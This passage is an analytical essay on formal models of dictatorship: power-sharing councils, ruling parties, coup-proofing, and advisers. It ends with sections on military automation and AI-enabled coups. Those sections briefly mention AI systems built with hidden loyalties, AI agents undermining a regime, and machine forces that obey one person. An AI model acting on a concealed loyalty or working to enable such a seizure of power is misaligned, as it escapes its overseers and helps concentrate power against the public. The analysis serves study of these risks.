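This also makes cheating less attractive, because a ruler who expects to stay longer has more to lose. Let φ be the probability that a rebellion succeeds against a ruler who has not paid, and V the total value the ruler expects from future years, measured from next year. Cheating in a good year gains the ruler the allies' whole share, μβ, where β is the payment for each unit of power they hold. The expected loss from risking a rebellion is φδV. The ruler keeps the deal if this loss is at least μβ.

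If π is the probability of a good year, the ruler keeps the deal without a council when

δ ≥ μβ/(μβ + φ(π − μβ)),

and with one when

δ ≥ μβ/(μβ + πφ(1 − μβ)).

The second requirement is always easier to meet. Suppose that π is 0.8, the allies' share is 0.3 and the ruler's discount factor is 0.53. Cheating gains the ruler 0.3, and its expected cost is:

| Chance that a rebellion succeeds | Cost of cheating without a council | Cost of cheating with a council | Does the ruler keep the deal? |
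|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.51 | Yes, with or without a council |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.32 | Only with a council |
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.19 | No |

A council matters only when the allies are moderately strong. If they are stronger than that, the ruler keeps the deal without one. If they are weak, they can sit on the council and see from the accounts how much the ruler is taking from them, but they can do little about it.

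The middle range is also rather narrow here, since with an even chance of a successful rebellion the council lowers the required discount factor only from 0.55 to 0.52. The council matters more when crises are common. If only half of all years are good, the requirement falls from 0.75 to 0.63, because without a council the allies would have to consider rebelling every other year. Reliable information about revenue should therefore matter most in countries whose income is unstable.

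The model also assumes that if a ruler cheats and survives, the old bargain continues with new allies in place of those who rebelled, and no one punishes the ruler for the past cheating. If allies remembered it, the threat of rebellion would be stronger, and some of the failed deals in the table might hold.

### When the ruler becomes stronger

Boix and Svolik conclude that power-sharing collapses when too much power shifts to the ruler, because the ruler no longer fears a rebellion. A council can delay this but cannot prevent it. However, they add in a footnote that a stronger ruler also needs fewer allies, which makes a new deal easier to honour, so the overall effect can go either way.

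Suppose the ruler gives the allies 0.6 for each unit of power they bring. With κ at 0.6 and λ at 0.1, the allies bring 0.5 and receive 0.3. If λ rises to 0.3, they bring 0.3 and receive only 0.18, so the ruler gains less by cheating them. Whether power-sharing becomes easier or harder then depends on how far the chance of a successful rebellion falls. With a council, if that chance drops from 50 to 30 percent, the discount factor the ruler needs to keep the deal falls from 0.52 to 0.48, which makes power-sharing easier. If it drops to 20 percent, the required discount factor rises to 0.58.

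The ruler may therefore share power reliably with a smaller group, but first has to drop allies who held two fifths of the old coalition's power and had also been made promises. A modest increase in the ruler's strength could ruin some insiders while making the others more secure. Once λ exceeds 0.4, the effect is no longer mixed, because no combination of notables can govern without the ruler and the threat of replacement no longer deters the ruler.

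The effect of a power shift also depends on how quickly the ruler and allies can agree on new terms. Boix and Svolik expect that if renegotiation fails, the ruler will cheat in every period and the allies will stay only until a more attractive challenger appears, so leaders will change often.

### The Politburo under Stalin and after him

Boix and Svolik's Soviet case is the Politburo, the Communist Party's highest decision-making body. From 1919 until Stalin's purges of 1936–38, its members generally discussed and decided important questions together, following formal rules on membership, agenda and procedure. The Politburo then lost this function, though its rules remained.

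After the purges, those rules barely changed, but Stalin made the decisions with a shifting group of four to eight others. He chose its members and decided when and where they met, often late at night, and nobody kept records. By Boix and Svolik's account, he had become strong enough to rule alone, and his associates could no longer remove him.

They offer two pieces of evidence that Stalin's power was the cause. During the Second World War, Stalin had to give his associates more freedom to run their own parts of the government, and as soon as the war ended he attacked them one after another to restore his dominance. From 1950 to 1952, when his health was declining and he was often away from Moscow, his associates held about 40 formal meetings a year without him and used regular committees, agendas and defined responsibilities. These habits became the basis of the collective leadership that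 followed his death in 1953.

At the meetings they held in Stalin's absence, his lieutenants set rules for dealing with one another, which they could enforce because they were roughly equal partners. Those meetings do not show that they could restrain Stalin himself. He also ruled until he died, which is hard to reconcile with the expectation that leaders will change often once power-sharing breaks down. Stalin is better understood as a ruler outside the model's range, whom even a united group of allies could not replace.

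The revived Politburo did give its members some warning. In 1957 several of them saw that Nikita Khrushchev was increasingly acting alone, took this as a sign that he meant to eliminate them politically, and tried to unseat him. They failed, but unlike Stalin's associates in the 1940s, they were able to make a serious attempt. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964.

### Why a ruler might let supporters talk to one another

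In Boix and Svolik's model, allies use a council to learn how much there is to share. In Myerson's (2008) *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, they use it instead to learn how the ruler treats the other allies.

In Myerson's model, a leader must defeat the current ruler in battle and then fight off challengers who arrive at random. Captains fight for the leader in return for an income after victory. But between battles the victorious leader can collect taxes without their help, and so has a reason to stop paying them, as the captains know before they fight.

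The ruler's credibility depends on whether the captains can communicate with each other. An absolute ruler, in Myerson's sense, deals with each captain separately. A cheated captain will not fight again, but the others do not find out. The ruler can therefore secretly cut the number of captains who are paid, and every captain has to worry that the army will be smaller in battle than the ruler described.

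A ruler with a court regularly brings the captains together, so they all learn when one of them has a grievance. Even an unexplained absence can alert them. A captain has no reason to invent a complaint, because the captain's income would end if the captains lost confidence in the ruler. Myerson calls the court weak if the captains can only refuse to fight the next challenger, and strong if their loss of confidence brings the ruler down at once.

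In Myerson's numerical example, the country yields 90 a year, a challenger arrives on average every five years, and each battle costs a captain 5. If all contenders have strong courts, each recruits 30 captains and promises each of them 2.5 a year. The winner pays out 75 a year and keeps 15. If the ruler discounts future income at 5 percent a year and has an even chance of winning each later battle, being ruler is worth 100 to him in peacetime.

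A ruler who stopped all payments would keep all 90 until the next challenger came, which is worth 360. With a weak court, the captains could do nothing in the meantime, so the ruler would cheat them. They foresee this and refuse to fight. With a strong court, a ruler who cheated would be removed immediately and gain nothing, so the captains can believe the promise.

The leader therefore gains by giving supporters the means to remove him. Without a strong court, he cannot recruit any captains against a rival who has 30, so he never reaches the position where cheating would be worth 360. An absolute leader can recruit captains only against rivals with about 12 or fewer, and a leader with a weak court only against rivals with about 16 or fewer.

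The captains could use the same power to demand more than 2.5. If they insisted on equal shares for everyone, including the leader, each recruit would take more from the existing members, who would then prefer a smaller group. In the example, rival oligarchies of this kind settle at 18 captains each. Like members of a small winning coalition in selectorate theory, these captains object to newcomers who dilute their share. This makes them weaker in battle than a monarch who can hire supporters at the lowest wage those supporters will accept.

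Boix and Svolik doubt that shared expectations of this sort decide real rebellions. They think the stakes are so high that allies rely on hard facts, such as who holds power and what each side is paying. The Soviet case gives them some support, since Stalin's associates met regularly without him from 1950 to 1952 and still did not remove him. But it is not a clean test, because they had good reason to fear him and, as his health failed, could wait.

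In both accounts, a meeting place is useful only to people who can act on what they learn there. In Boix and Svolik's, a ruler has to gain power at the allies' expense to escape the threat of rebellion. In Myerson's, it may be enough to keep the allies from learning how the others are treated, even if each remains as powerful as before.

### Parties that control careers

A ruling party can give its members a career, which neither a salary nor a seat on a council provides. Magaloni argues that dictators make their promises believable by giving a party control of appointments. Members who serve the party loyally can then expect better posts later, without relying on the dictator's goodwill for each one.

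Most of the value of such a career comes from later promotions. Suppose a junior official with a discount factor of 0.8 will receive a post worth 1 next year. If its yearly value never changes, the post is worth 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 4 today. If promotions raise its yearly value by 10 percent a year, it is worth 0.8/(1 − 0.88), or about 6.7. The official then has much more to lose by joining a plot, although the party pays no more in the first year. But if the official thinks the party has only an even chance of keeping its promise, the value falls to 3.3, which is less than that of the fixed post.

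The party therefore has to control access to good jobs, and its members have to expect the party to last. A dictator can still purge people who become too powerful, but after too many purges the rest conclude that loyalty will not be rewarded. Magaloni thinks this system works particularly well on the rank and file and middle-level officials. The most senior figures have less left to gain, unless they might become ruler.

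Boix and Svolik recount that Mexico had more than 50 presidents in the first four decades after independence in 1821, one roughly every nine months. Violence returned with the revolution of 1910. In 1920 an insurrection toppled President Venustiano Carranza, who had backed a civilian to succeed him, and in 1923 about half the army joined a revolt over the next succession.

After an assassin killed Álvaro Obregón, Mexico's leading general, President Plutarco Elías Calles faced political and military bosses, none of whom could easily seize power alone. He barred the top generals from standing for president and persuaded the main parties to join a new national party, which later became the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI). About a quarter of the army rebelled when the party held its founding convention in March 1929. The government crushed the revolt, the last of its kind.

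Magaloni stresses that Calles also ruled out re-election, including his own. Mexico replaced its president every six years for most of the party's roughly 70 years in power. This gave ambitious politicians a reason to wait their turn and reduced what they could gain by force. To someone with a discount factor of 0.9, an office that yields one unit of benefit a year is worth 10 units if held for life but 4.7 if held for six years.

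Mexican presidents were powerful in office, and each chose his own successor, though the choice had to suit the party bureaucracy, the unions and the state governments. The basic selectorate model does not easily explain why they left on schedule, because in that model the ruler matches every rival's offer and stays. Their departures are easier to explain if the party's other leaders would have resisted an attempt to remain.

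The timing fits Boix and Svolik's argument, since no one dominated Mexican politics when Calles founded the party. But power had already been divided among the revolution's generals for years, and they had fought one another. An even balance of power may have made the bargain possible, but it does not explain why the generals accepted it in 1929 and not in 1920.

Magaloni adds that multiparty elections can strengthen insiders even when the ruling party always wins. A faction leader whom the dictator has mistreated can leave, found a new party and take voters along, which is less dangerous than organising a coup. The dictator therefore has to treat potential defectors better than he would in a one-party state. Cancelling elections would remove this threat, but it would also unite the factions that benefit from elections.

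Most ruling parties give their members less protection than the PRI did. By Boix and Svolik's count, between 80 and 90 percent of dictatorships had at least one political party from 1950 to 1990, so the existence of a party is, by itself, little evidence that its members are protected. According to Meng and colleagues, many ruling parties do not outlive their founder. Parties created by a sitting president are usually personal instruments, while parties that existed before the regime took power are more likely to have their own base of support. In *Accessing the State*, Meng argues that institutions restrain a leader only if they give other elites access to the state, and with it some control over power and resources.

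### Why rulers often refuse to share power

A ruler has little reason to accept such limits if nobody can punish a refusal. Meng and colleagues contrast two first presidents of newly independent African states. Ahmadou Ahidjo of Cameroon came to office without broad support and was vulnerable to removal, so he had to share power. Félix Houphouët-Boigny of Côte d'Ivoire had the standing of a founding father and could govern without constraints.

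Even a ruler who wants to make a binding promise may be unable to. If the ruler can easily dismiss a legislature, pack a court or ignore a term limit, a promise to respect these constraints is hard to believe. Meng and colleagues describe this as a Catch-22, because the countries that most need strong institutions to make promises believable are the ones that lack them. After the fall of Omar al-Bashir in 2019, Sudan's military promised elections within 39 months. Sudan had few institutions that could enforce that promise, and the military was still in power in 2022.

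Where institutions are weak, allies need another way to defend their share of power, such as command of troops. But anything that lets allies punish a ruler for breaking promises may also let them overthrow one who has kept them. *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Paine 2024) shows that this risk can lead a ruler to refuse a deal even when refusing will provoke a revolt.

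In a simplified example, a ruler and an opposition are dividing 100 units, and a revolt would destroy 10 of them. The opposition now has a 30 percent chance of winning, so a revolt is worth 27 to the opposition and 63 to the ruler. Both would be better off if the opposition peacefully took 30 and the ruler kept 70. But suppose the ruler can guarantee the opposition its share only by giving it a position in the state that raises its chance of winning to 60 percent. A revolt would then be worth 54 to the opposition, which would no longer settle for 30. The ruler could keep at most 46 by sharing power and expects 63 from fighting now, so the ruler fights.

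In this case, the obstacle is that the opposition cannot promise not to use its new strength. Boix and Svolik's model does not have this problem, because a deal does not change how much power each side holds. In Paine's model, a deal does change it. An opposition that expects to become stronger may also accept temporary payments while it waits for a better offer. This makes the timing of a revolt hard to predict even when both sides understand the balance of power.

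Medieval European kings faced the same difficulty when they rewarded followers. Coins were scarce, so kings gave land, and the families that inherited it built up wealth and armed forces that the crown did not control. The Capetian kings of France, whose dynasty began in the tenth century, remained weaker than their most powerful dukes for centuries.

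## Soldiers and guards: the danger of arming supporters and of replacing them

Forces strong enough to protect a ruler can also overthrow the ruler, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. An army can pose this threat as soon as it has weapons and a commander, whereas the land that medieval kings gave away took generations to produce rivals to the crown.

In the usual account, a ruler who keeps the army weak to prevent a coup risks losing to a foreign enemy or a rebellion. Costa Rica has no army at all. Rulers who face grave threats cannot safely do without one, so under the usual account they will build strong armies and run a greater risk of coups.

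### Why a grave threat can keep an army loyal

McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that this account ignores what happens to a general after a successful coup. In their model, a ruler appoints a general and provides resources, and the general then stays loyal or attempts a coup. Whoever holds power afterwards faces an outside threat, which can be a foreign army or a domestic rebellion. A general who has seized power must defeat that threat to enjoy the benefits of power.

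An army of strength M defeats an opponent of strength X with probability M/(M + X). The army's strength is its resources multiplied by the general's competence, and the ruler's own defences have a strength of 1. Ruling the country is worth 1 to the general, and death or prison is worth 0. If the general's present privileges are worth b, a coup attempt costs c and the outside threat has strength T, the general compares

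loyalty: b × M/(M + T)

coup: M/(M + 1) × M/(M + T) − c.

With an army of strength 4, privileges worth 0.4 and a cost of 0.2, the results are:

| Outside threat (T) | Army's chance of defeating it | Value of loyalty | Value of a coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 40% | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 12 | 25% | 0.10 | 0.00 |

A larger threat makes the general less likely to hold power after a coup, while what the general loses by attempting one stays the same. With these numbers, the general prefers a coup only if the threat is smaller than 4.

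The ruler can also adjust the size of the army. Against a threat of 1, cutting the army's strength from 4 to 2.2 keeps the general loyal but lowers the army's chance of defeating the threat from 80 to 69 percent. Against a threat of 12, the ruler could double the army's strength to about 8 without provoking a coup. In this model, a ruler who knows the size of the threat can therefore always prevent a coup, sometimes by leaving the country poorly defended.

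McMahon and Slantchev argue that real coups happen because the general knows more about threats than the ruler does. Suppose the ruler cannot tell whether the threat is 1 or 12. An army of 2.2 will stay loyal either way but has only about a 15 percent chance against the larger threat. An army of 8 will stay loyal if the threat is large, but if it is small, the general will attempt a coup and has an 89 percent chance of overcoming the ruler's defences. In their account, a ruler who learns as much as the general no longer has to gamble on the size of the army.

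The argument holds only if the threat outlasts the ruler. A foreign invader will attack whoever holds the capital, but protesters who want one man gone may go home once the army removes him. The insiders who ousted the presidents of Algeria and Sudan in 2019 had reason to hope that doing so would end the protests.

The model also implies that rulers should appoint the ablest general available and limit the army's budget, because competence and money both strengthen the army but only money costs the ruler anything. Egorov and Sonin reach the opposite conclusion because they define competence differently, as skill at recognising when the enemy is weak and so when betrayal is safe. Real officers probably have some of both kinds of competence, so neither result settles whom a dictator should appoint.

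### An army can also do nothing

In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a loyal general always fights the outsiders and loses everything if they win. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (Paine 2022) adds a second form of disloyalty, in which the army stands aside and lets an uprising or rebellion succeed. Competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, so they have little reason to save the ruler. Paine thinks this is the main reason dictators fear competent armies, ahead of the risk of a coup.

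Adding this option to the table changes the result, although the extension is only an illustration and does not come from Paine's model. Suppose the general would keep privileges worth 0.14 under a new government, about a third of their present value. The general still attempts a coup when the threat is 1 and stays loyal when it is 6. When the threat is 12, however, fighting for the ruler is worth only 0.10, so the general stands aside. A threat this grave still rules out a coup, but it now also leaves the ruler without the army's protection.

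If the rebels intended to execute the officers, the general would gain nothing by standing aside and would fight. Paine therefore concludes that only radical movements, which threaten everyone at the top of the regime, make a competent army loyal.

*Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators* (Svolik 2012) describes examples of both responses from the Arab uprisings of 2011. Tunisia's presidents kept their army small, poorly equipped and out of politics. When soldiers tried to take part in the ruling party's congress in 1979, President Habib Bourguiba refused to attend and dismissed the defence minister. This army was unlikely to stage a coup, but it also had few privileges to defend. When protests overwhelmed the police, the army's chief of staff, Rachid Ammar, defied President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali's orders to help them, and Ben Ali fled the country.

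Syria's ruling family favoured its own religious minority, the Alawis, for key security posts. Alawi officers could expect to fall with the regime, so they had a strong reason to fight for it. In Bahrain, 1,200 troops from neighbouring Saudi Arabia helped save the monarchy. Those soldiers had careers at home, and a new Bahraini government could have offered them little in return for standing aside.

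### What soldiers can demand

An army that neither rebels nor stands aside may still demand a lot from the ruler in return. In most dictatorships the police and internal security agencies handle everyday repression, but they lack the numbers and equipment to stop tens of thousands of protesters, so soldiers are the ruler's last resort. Svolik (2013), in *Contracting on Violence*, argues that the army gains its bargaining power when the opposition is large, organised and potentially violent, because no other force can defeat such an opposition.

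Svolik expects the relationship between ruler and army to change as the ruler's need for soldiers grows. A ruler who has little need for soldiers, or who is willing to risk an uprising, can keep them under full political control. Tunisia's governments called out the army during a general strike in 1978 and riots in 1984 and 2008, and each time the soldiers went straight back to barracks.

When the need is moderate, the two sides bargain by taking risks. The army hints at a coup to win money and independence, and the government defies it to find out whether the threat is serious. Either can push too far and cause a coup that both wanted to avoid. Svolik sees the same contest in Pakistan under an elected government. In 1998 Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif, still popular after a landslide victory, forced out an army chief who had proposed giving the military a permanent role in security policy.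 In 1999, when Sharif was less popular, he tried to dismiss the next chief, Pervez Musharraf, and the army overthrew him.

If the ruler cannot survive without the army, the army in effect governs. In 1936 the Cuban president, Miguel Mariano Gómez, vetoed a bill to expand the army's role in rural education. The army chief, Fulgencio Batista, asked Congress to impeach Gómez. Congress did so because it feared a coup, and the next president did what the army wanted.

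Svolik's conclusion that a grave threat gives soldiers more power seems to contradict McMahon and Slantchev's conclusion that it makes them loyal. But McMahon and Slantchev hold the general's privileges fixed, so the general cannot ask for more. Once bargaining is possible, both conclusions can hold, because a grave threat may make a coup less attractive while letting the army demand more for its help. Batista got his way in 1936 without a coup, so a count of coups would miss how much power he had.

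### Arming allies on purpose

Rulers sometimes give allies military power because allies who can defend themselves have more reason to believe a ruler's promises. Meng and colleagues give the example of a ruler who appoints a defence minister instead of keeping the post. The minister gains control of military appointments and direct contact with troop commanders, and can credibly threaten a coup if the ruler later tries to take away the minister's share of the spoils. Meng and colleagues call this the commitment effect. But the minister could also stage a coup against a ruler who has kept every promise, which they call the threat-enhancing effect.

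In Chad, a peace agreement in 1979 divided the presidency, the vice-presidency and the defence ministry among the three main warring parties. As Paine recounts, the defence minister used his troops to attack the government before the armies had merged, and won in 1982. In Iraq, the Kurds had a militia that could fight back if Baghdad broke its promises of regional autonomy. When wars with the United States weakened the central government, the Kurds' established government and army also allowed them to break away in practice.

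Meng and colleagues set out three conditions that determine whether a ruler shares power despite this danger. First, a challenger must be able to punish a ruler who refuses, by revolting or by withdrawing something the ruler needs, such as investment.

The second is that the challenger will hold back once inside the government. Scholars of postcolonial Africa disagree about how often this holds. Philip Roessler thinks rulers' promises to rival ethnic groups remain unreliable even after those groups join the government, so the groups still have reason to strike. Anne Meng thinks some positions let the people who hold them stop the ruler from accumulating more power, which protects their future share and gives them a reason to wait.

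The third condition is that the ruler accepts the loss of income and control, and some rulers will not, even to save their own position. Suppose a ruler with a discount factor of 0.9 can share power and safely keep 50 a year forever, which is worth 500 today. If the ruler instead keeps 100 a year with a 5 percent yearly chance of losing everything, that is worth 100/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95), or about 690. A ruler who cares only about income will therefore refuse to share, even though a successful revolt will come sooner or later. In this example, sharing is the better choice only if the yearly risk exceeds about 11 percent.

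Machines that fight for the ruler could lower the yearly risk of a successful revolt, which would make refusal more attractive, and could deprive the defence minister of the power to punish. The ruler would no longer have to arm allies who might then attack, but those allies would have less reason to believe the ruler's promises.

### Machines that obey one person

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes two ways security forces limit a government, both of which automation weakens. If the government treats them badly, or harms the part of the population they come from, they can overthrow it or let others do so. Soldiers and whole units can also refuse particular orders.

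Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in a Forethought report that if robots and drones could fully replace soldiers and obeyed only one person, that person would need no human backing to seize or keep power, and could give orders that human soldiers would refuse.

The authors expect designers to face pressure to make military AI obey the law, and they do not expect it to be loyal to one leader automatically. But a head of state is often also commander-in-chief, and so has a respectable reason to demand obedience. In one of their scenarios, a country in a tense standoff with a rival hurriedly buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which takes priority. In some circumstances, the robots then carry out the head of state's illegal orders.

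The whole army does not have to consist of machines, either. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview with Filan, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers in a coup mainly want to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore seize radio stations and important buildings to persuade everyone else that the coup has already succeeded, and a tenth of the army may be enough. Davidson applies the same reasoning to an automated force, arguing that the plotter wins if 10 percent of it obeys him and the other 90 percent is built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

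That example should worry a dictator, because machines that stay out of political disputes will not stop a colonel who controls the other tenth from taking power, just as they will not stop the dictator from taking more. To be safe, the dictator needs machines that take the dictator's side.

Even a small machine force of that kind could make a large difference. In the earlier example with an outside threat of 1, the general preferred a coup, worth 0.44, to loyalty, worth 0.32. If a drone guard raised the ruler's own defences from 1 to 3, the coup would be worth only 0.26, and the general would stay loyal with the same army and privileges. The ruler could then cut those privileges by almost a fifth before a coup became attractive again. In Boix and Svolik's terms, the guard raises the ruler's own power, λ. This calculation assumes the drones themselves are loyal.

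### How far automation has gone

Russia and Ukraine have both used fully autonomous drones that killed combatants, according to Palladium's *War by Other Means*, but by late 2026 such weapons were still far from replacing armies. Most drones still need a continuous link to a human operator. Because each side jams the other's radio signals, both also guide drones through thin fibre-optic cables, which limit how far the drones can fly.

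The United States is reorganising its forces around such weapons. On 30 September 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which will develop robotic and autonomous capabilities across the armed services and should start work in late 2027 (Trevithick, 2026, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*). Reuters' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) links the command to a shift from costly conventional weapons to cheaper AI-driven ones. Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that an internal memo set near-term deadlines for the work two months after the announcement.

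Each armed service will also set up its own component command, as Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*. If the services keep some control over their own machines, several groups of officers will still have a say in how the country uses those machines. A dictator worried about coups might prefer several commands that could check one another, or a single chain of command under his direct control.

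These developments concern war against foreign armies, so they are weak evidence about what any government has done, or could do, with autonomous weapons at home. Domestic use could be easier or harder. Protesters in a city square are close by and unlikely to have military jamming equipment, so the limits these weapons face at the front matter less there. But a ruler usually wants to disperse a crowd, arrest its organisers and get people back to work, and a drone built to destroy vehicles is poorly suited to that.

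McMahon and Slantchev point out that some weapons, such as submarines and fighter jets, help against a foreign enemy but are of little use in a coup. Small armed drones could be useful for both, so a government that buys them for war may also acquire a palace guard, even if it didn't plan to.

The political scientist Heather Roff argued early, in *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016), that people debating autonomous weapons should consider domestic use as much as international use. One reader replied that these weapons could matter without replacing every soldier, because even less advanced versions could reduce the number of loyal troops a regime needs. In selectorate theory, that could mean a smaller winning coalition.

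### The people behind the machines

According to Palladium's essay, humans will move into maintenance, refinement and training as machines take over the fighting. Whether these people become the new guards depends on what they could do to the ruler in a crisis. Paine's distinction between two forms of disloyalty helps to classify them.

Whoever commands the machines can hold them back or use them against the ruler. The engineers who update the software may be able to do the same by changing whose orders the machines accept. A developer could also give an AI system a loyalty hidden from the ruler.

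Mechanics are in a weaker position. They can let machines break down but cannot easily use the machines against anyone, and a refusal to work may take weeks to have much effect. Companies that supply chips and spare parts act even more slowly, but the ruler cannot arrest a foreign supplier, unlike a palace guard.

A made-up example shows how the guardianship dilemma can return. Suppose a machine force needs four teams, for command, software, maintenance and supply, and that each has a 5 percent chance of refusing to work during an uprising. Suppose also that each command or software team has a 1 percent chance of turning the machines on the ruler. If the teams decide independently, the risks are:

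| Who runs the machines | Chance that they fail the ruler | Chance that someone turns them on the ruler |
|---|---|---|
| One team for each job | 19% | 2% |
| Two teams for each job, and either can do it alone | 1% | 4% |
| Two teams for each job, and both must agree | 34% | 0.02% |
| Only maintenance and supply teams, one of each | 10% | 0% |

Backup teams nearly eliminate the risk that the machines will stand idle, but they double the number of people who could use the machines in a coup. Requiring two teams to agree makes a coup less likely but makes it more likely that the machines will stand idle. In practice, the teams' risks would probably not be independent, because every team would be watching the same uprising and trying to guess who would win. So backup teams would help less than the table suggests.

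Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. Like the third arrangement in the table, these rules make military AI harder for a leader to misuse, partly by making the leader depend on more people, so a dictator has strong reason to reject them.

In the last row, the ruler commands the machines personally and AI maintains their software. No human team can then turn the machines against the ruler, but mechanics and suppliers can still abandon the ruler. Forethought's conclusion that a ruler could do without human backing holds only if AI takes over these jobs too. Automation may therefore protect rulers from coups before it protects them from people who stop working.

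Officers also have some say in whether the army adopts robots. Meng and colleagues note that generals usually oppose bringing former rebels into a national army, partly because it reduces their own influence. Robots would reduce that influence further, and a ruler may need the same generals to test, buy and deploy the robots.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) raises a different objection. It argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run because machines are not truly loyal. AI agents could break the law or undermine the regime, and the state would have no way to punish them. This is a real weakness, since rulers keep soldiers loyal with pay and the threat of punishment, and neither has an obvious equivalent for a drone. But the paper treats attempts to make AI reliably obedient as futile, which is a much stronger claim than that they are imperfect.

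Unreliable machines would not necessarily restore the old guards' influence, either. A drone that fails to carry out an order has no ambition to rule and no allies to reward. Its failures benefit the people who can repair it, and the more often it fails, the more the ruler has to pay them.

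## Watching rivals: information inside the ruling elite

A ruler with loyal soldiers, or with machines that never fail, still has to know whom to use them against, and a disloyal minister behaves much like a loyal one until the day of the coup. The ruler's allies have a similar problem, because they cannot see how much he is taking or what the other allies intend. Information can therefore matter as much as force, since a ruler who hears of a colonel's plot a week early is in little danger from it, even if the colonel has a thousand troops.

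In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) argue that a ruler who depends on information that only a subordinate has in effect shares power with that subordinate. If so, a machine that gave the ruler the same information would weaken the subordinate, even one who kept his office, salary and troops.

### Why rulers avoid the ablest advisers

In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), Egorov and Sonin first argued that able subordinates know when betrayal is safe. The 2026 paper generalizes their model.

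In each period the ruler is vulnerable with probability q, but he does not know whether he is. He can take precautions, which always work but lower his payoff, or take a risk, which has no downside unless he is vulnerable, in which case he loses power. To help him decide, he appoints an adviser with accuracy θ, which runs from 0.5 (a coin toss) to 1 (always right).

An adviser who sees signs of danger can report them and collect a wage w, or hide them. If he hides them and the ruler falls, the new ruler pays him a reward R. If he hides them and the ruler survives, because the danger was not real, he suffers a punishment π. He hides the danger when

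R > w + (w + π) × (1 − q)(1 − θ)/(qθ).

The fraction at the end is the odds that the warning is a false alarm. A better adviser has fewer false alarms and therefore fears punishment less, so a smaller reward is enough to buy him.

Suppose that q is 0.2, the wage is 1 and the punishment is 2. Suppose also that rivals' offers average 3, with small offers more common than large ones (an exponential distribution). The results are:

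| Adviser's accuracy | Reward needed to buy the adviser | Chance that the ruler falls | Chance that the ruler pays for precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 9 | 8.6% | 42% |
| 75% | 5 | 7.8% | 28% |
| 90% | 2.3 | 10.3% | 14% |
| 100% | 1 | 14.3% | 6% |

A poor adviser misses real dangers and wastes money on imaginary ones, while a perfect adviser sees every danger but often sells the knowledge. If precautions cost 10 and the ruler values his office at 50, he does best with the 90 percent adviser. If he values it at 90, he does best with the 75 percent adviser, because he cares more about his safety than about the cost of precautions.

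Egorov and Sonin add that a ruler can safely appoint more competent advisers if he appoints two and each decides independently what to report. An adviser considering hiding a warning must then guess whether the other will hide it too, which makes betrayal riskier.

In these models the adviser helps somebody else take power. In *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, Gehlbach describes a newer model he wrote with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, in which the deputy can take power himself. An able deputy is then more dangerous, both because he is more likely to win and because he would be better at preventing the next coup, which makes office worth more to him, according to the summary in the American Economic Association's *Models of Autocracy* (2026).

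In the model, rulers therefore choose deputies of middling ability, as Stalin did with Vyacheslav Molotov. Very weak rulers do without a deputy; Gehlbach's example is Uganda's Idi Amin. Only a highly capable ruler can safely employ a highly capable deputy, as Kemal Atatürk did with İsmet İnönü.

### How repression leads to worse advice

How dangerous it is for a ruler to lose office depends partly on what he has done to his rivals. In the 2026 model, the winner of each power struggle decides whether to execute the loser. An execution makes a challenge in the next period less likely, but it also gives the winner a permanent reputation for repression. Whoever defeats him later will execute him, because a former ruler with that reputation would execute the victor if he returned to power. A ruler who has killed his rivals therefore has more to lose, and he replaces able advisers with less able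 ones who are less likely to betray him.

There is always an equilibrium in which every winner kills the loser, because a winner who expects to be killed anyway gains nothing by sparing a rival. Under some conditions there is also a peaceful equilibrium, in which losers live and sometimes return to power. Egorov and Sonin note that 17 of Mexico's 54 nineteenth-century leaders held the office more than once.

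In the example above, moving from the 90 percent adviser to the 75 percent adviser raises the ruler's chance of making a wrong decision from 15 to 24 percent, entirely because he takes more needless precautions. His chance of falling in any one contest drops from 10.3 to 7.8 percent. With other numbers it might stay the same, but it would not rise, because a ruler with more to lose always picks an adviser who leaves him at least as safe. This part of the model therefore explains rulers who are badly advised and overcautious better than it explains rulers who start disastrous wars.

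To explain the wars, Egorov and Sonin must also assume that advisers picked for loyalty give poor advice even on matters where betrayal was never an issue. This assumption is plausible, but it does not follow from the mathematics. They note that Vladimir Putin promoted as many as seven of his former bodyguards to high government posts. Before the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, he ignored military and foreign-policy experts unless they fully supported the decision.

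The model also implies that more effective repression makes advice worse. If surveillance lets a ruler stop new challengers before they appear, office becomes more valuable, so he has more to lose and chooses even less able advisers. This does not happen in the peaceful equilibrium, but that equilibrium exists under fewer conditions when repression works well. AI that finds opponents early could therefore lead rulers to choose less able advisers.

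AI that replaces those people could have the opposite effect. If a machine is right 90 percent of the time and always passes on its warnings, the ruler in the example falls 2 percent of the time instead of 10.3 percent, and he no longer has to give up accuracy to get loyalty. But this works only if no official chooses the machine's data or summarises its reports, because that official could still hide a warning, and would have better information than any vizier had about when to do it.

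### Two directions in which information can flow

AI could help a ruler learn about his allies and help them learn about him. These two uses have roughly opposite effects on a power-sharing deal.

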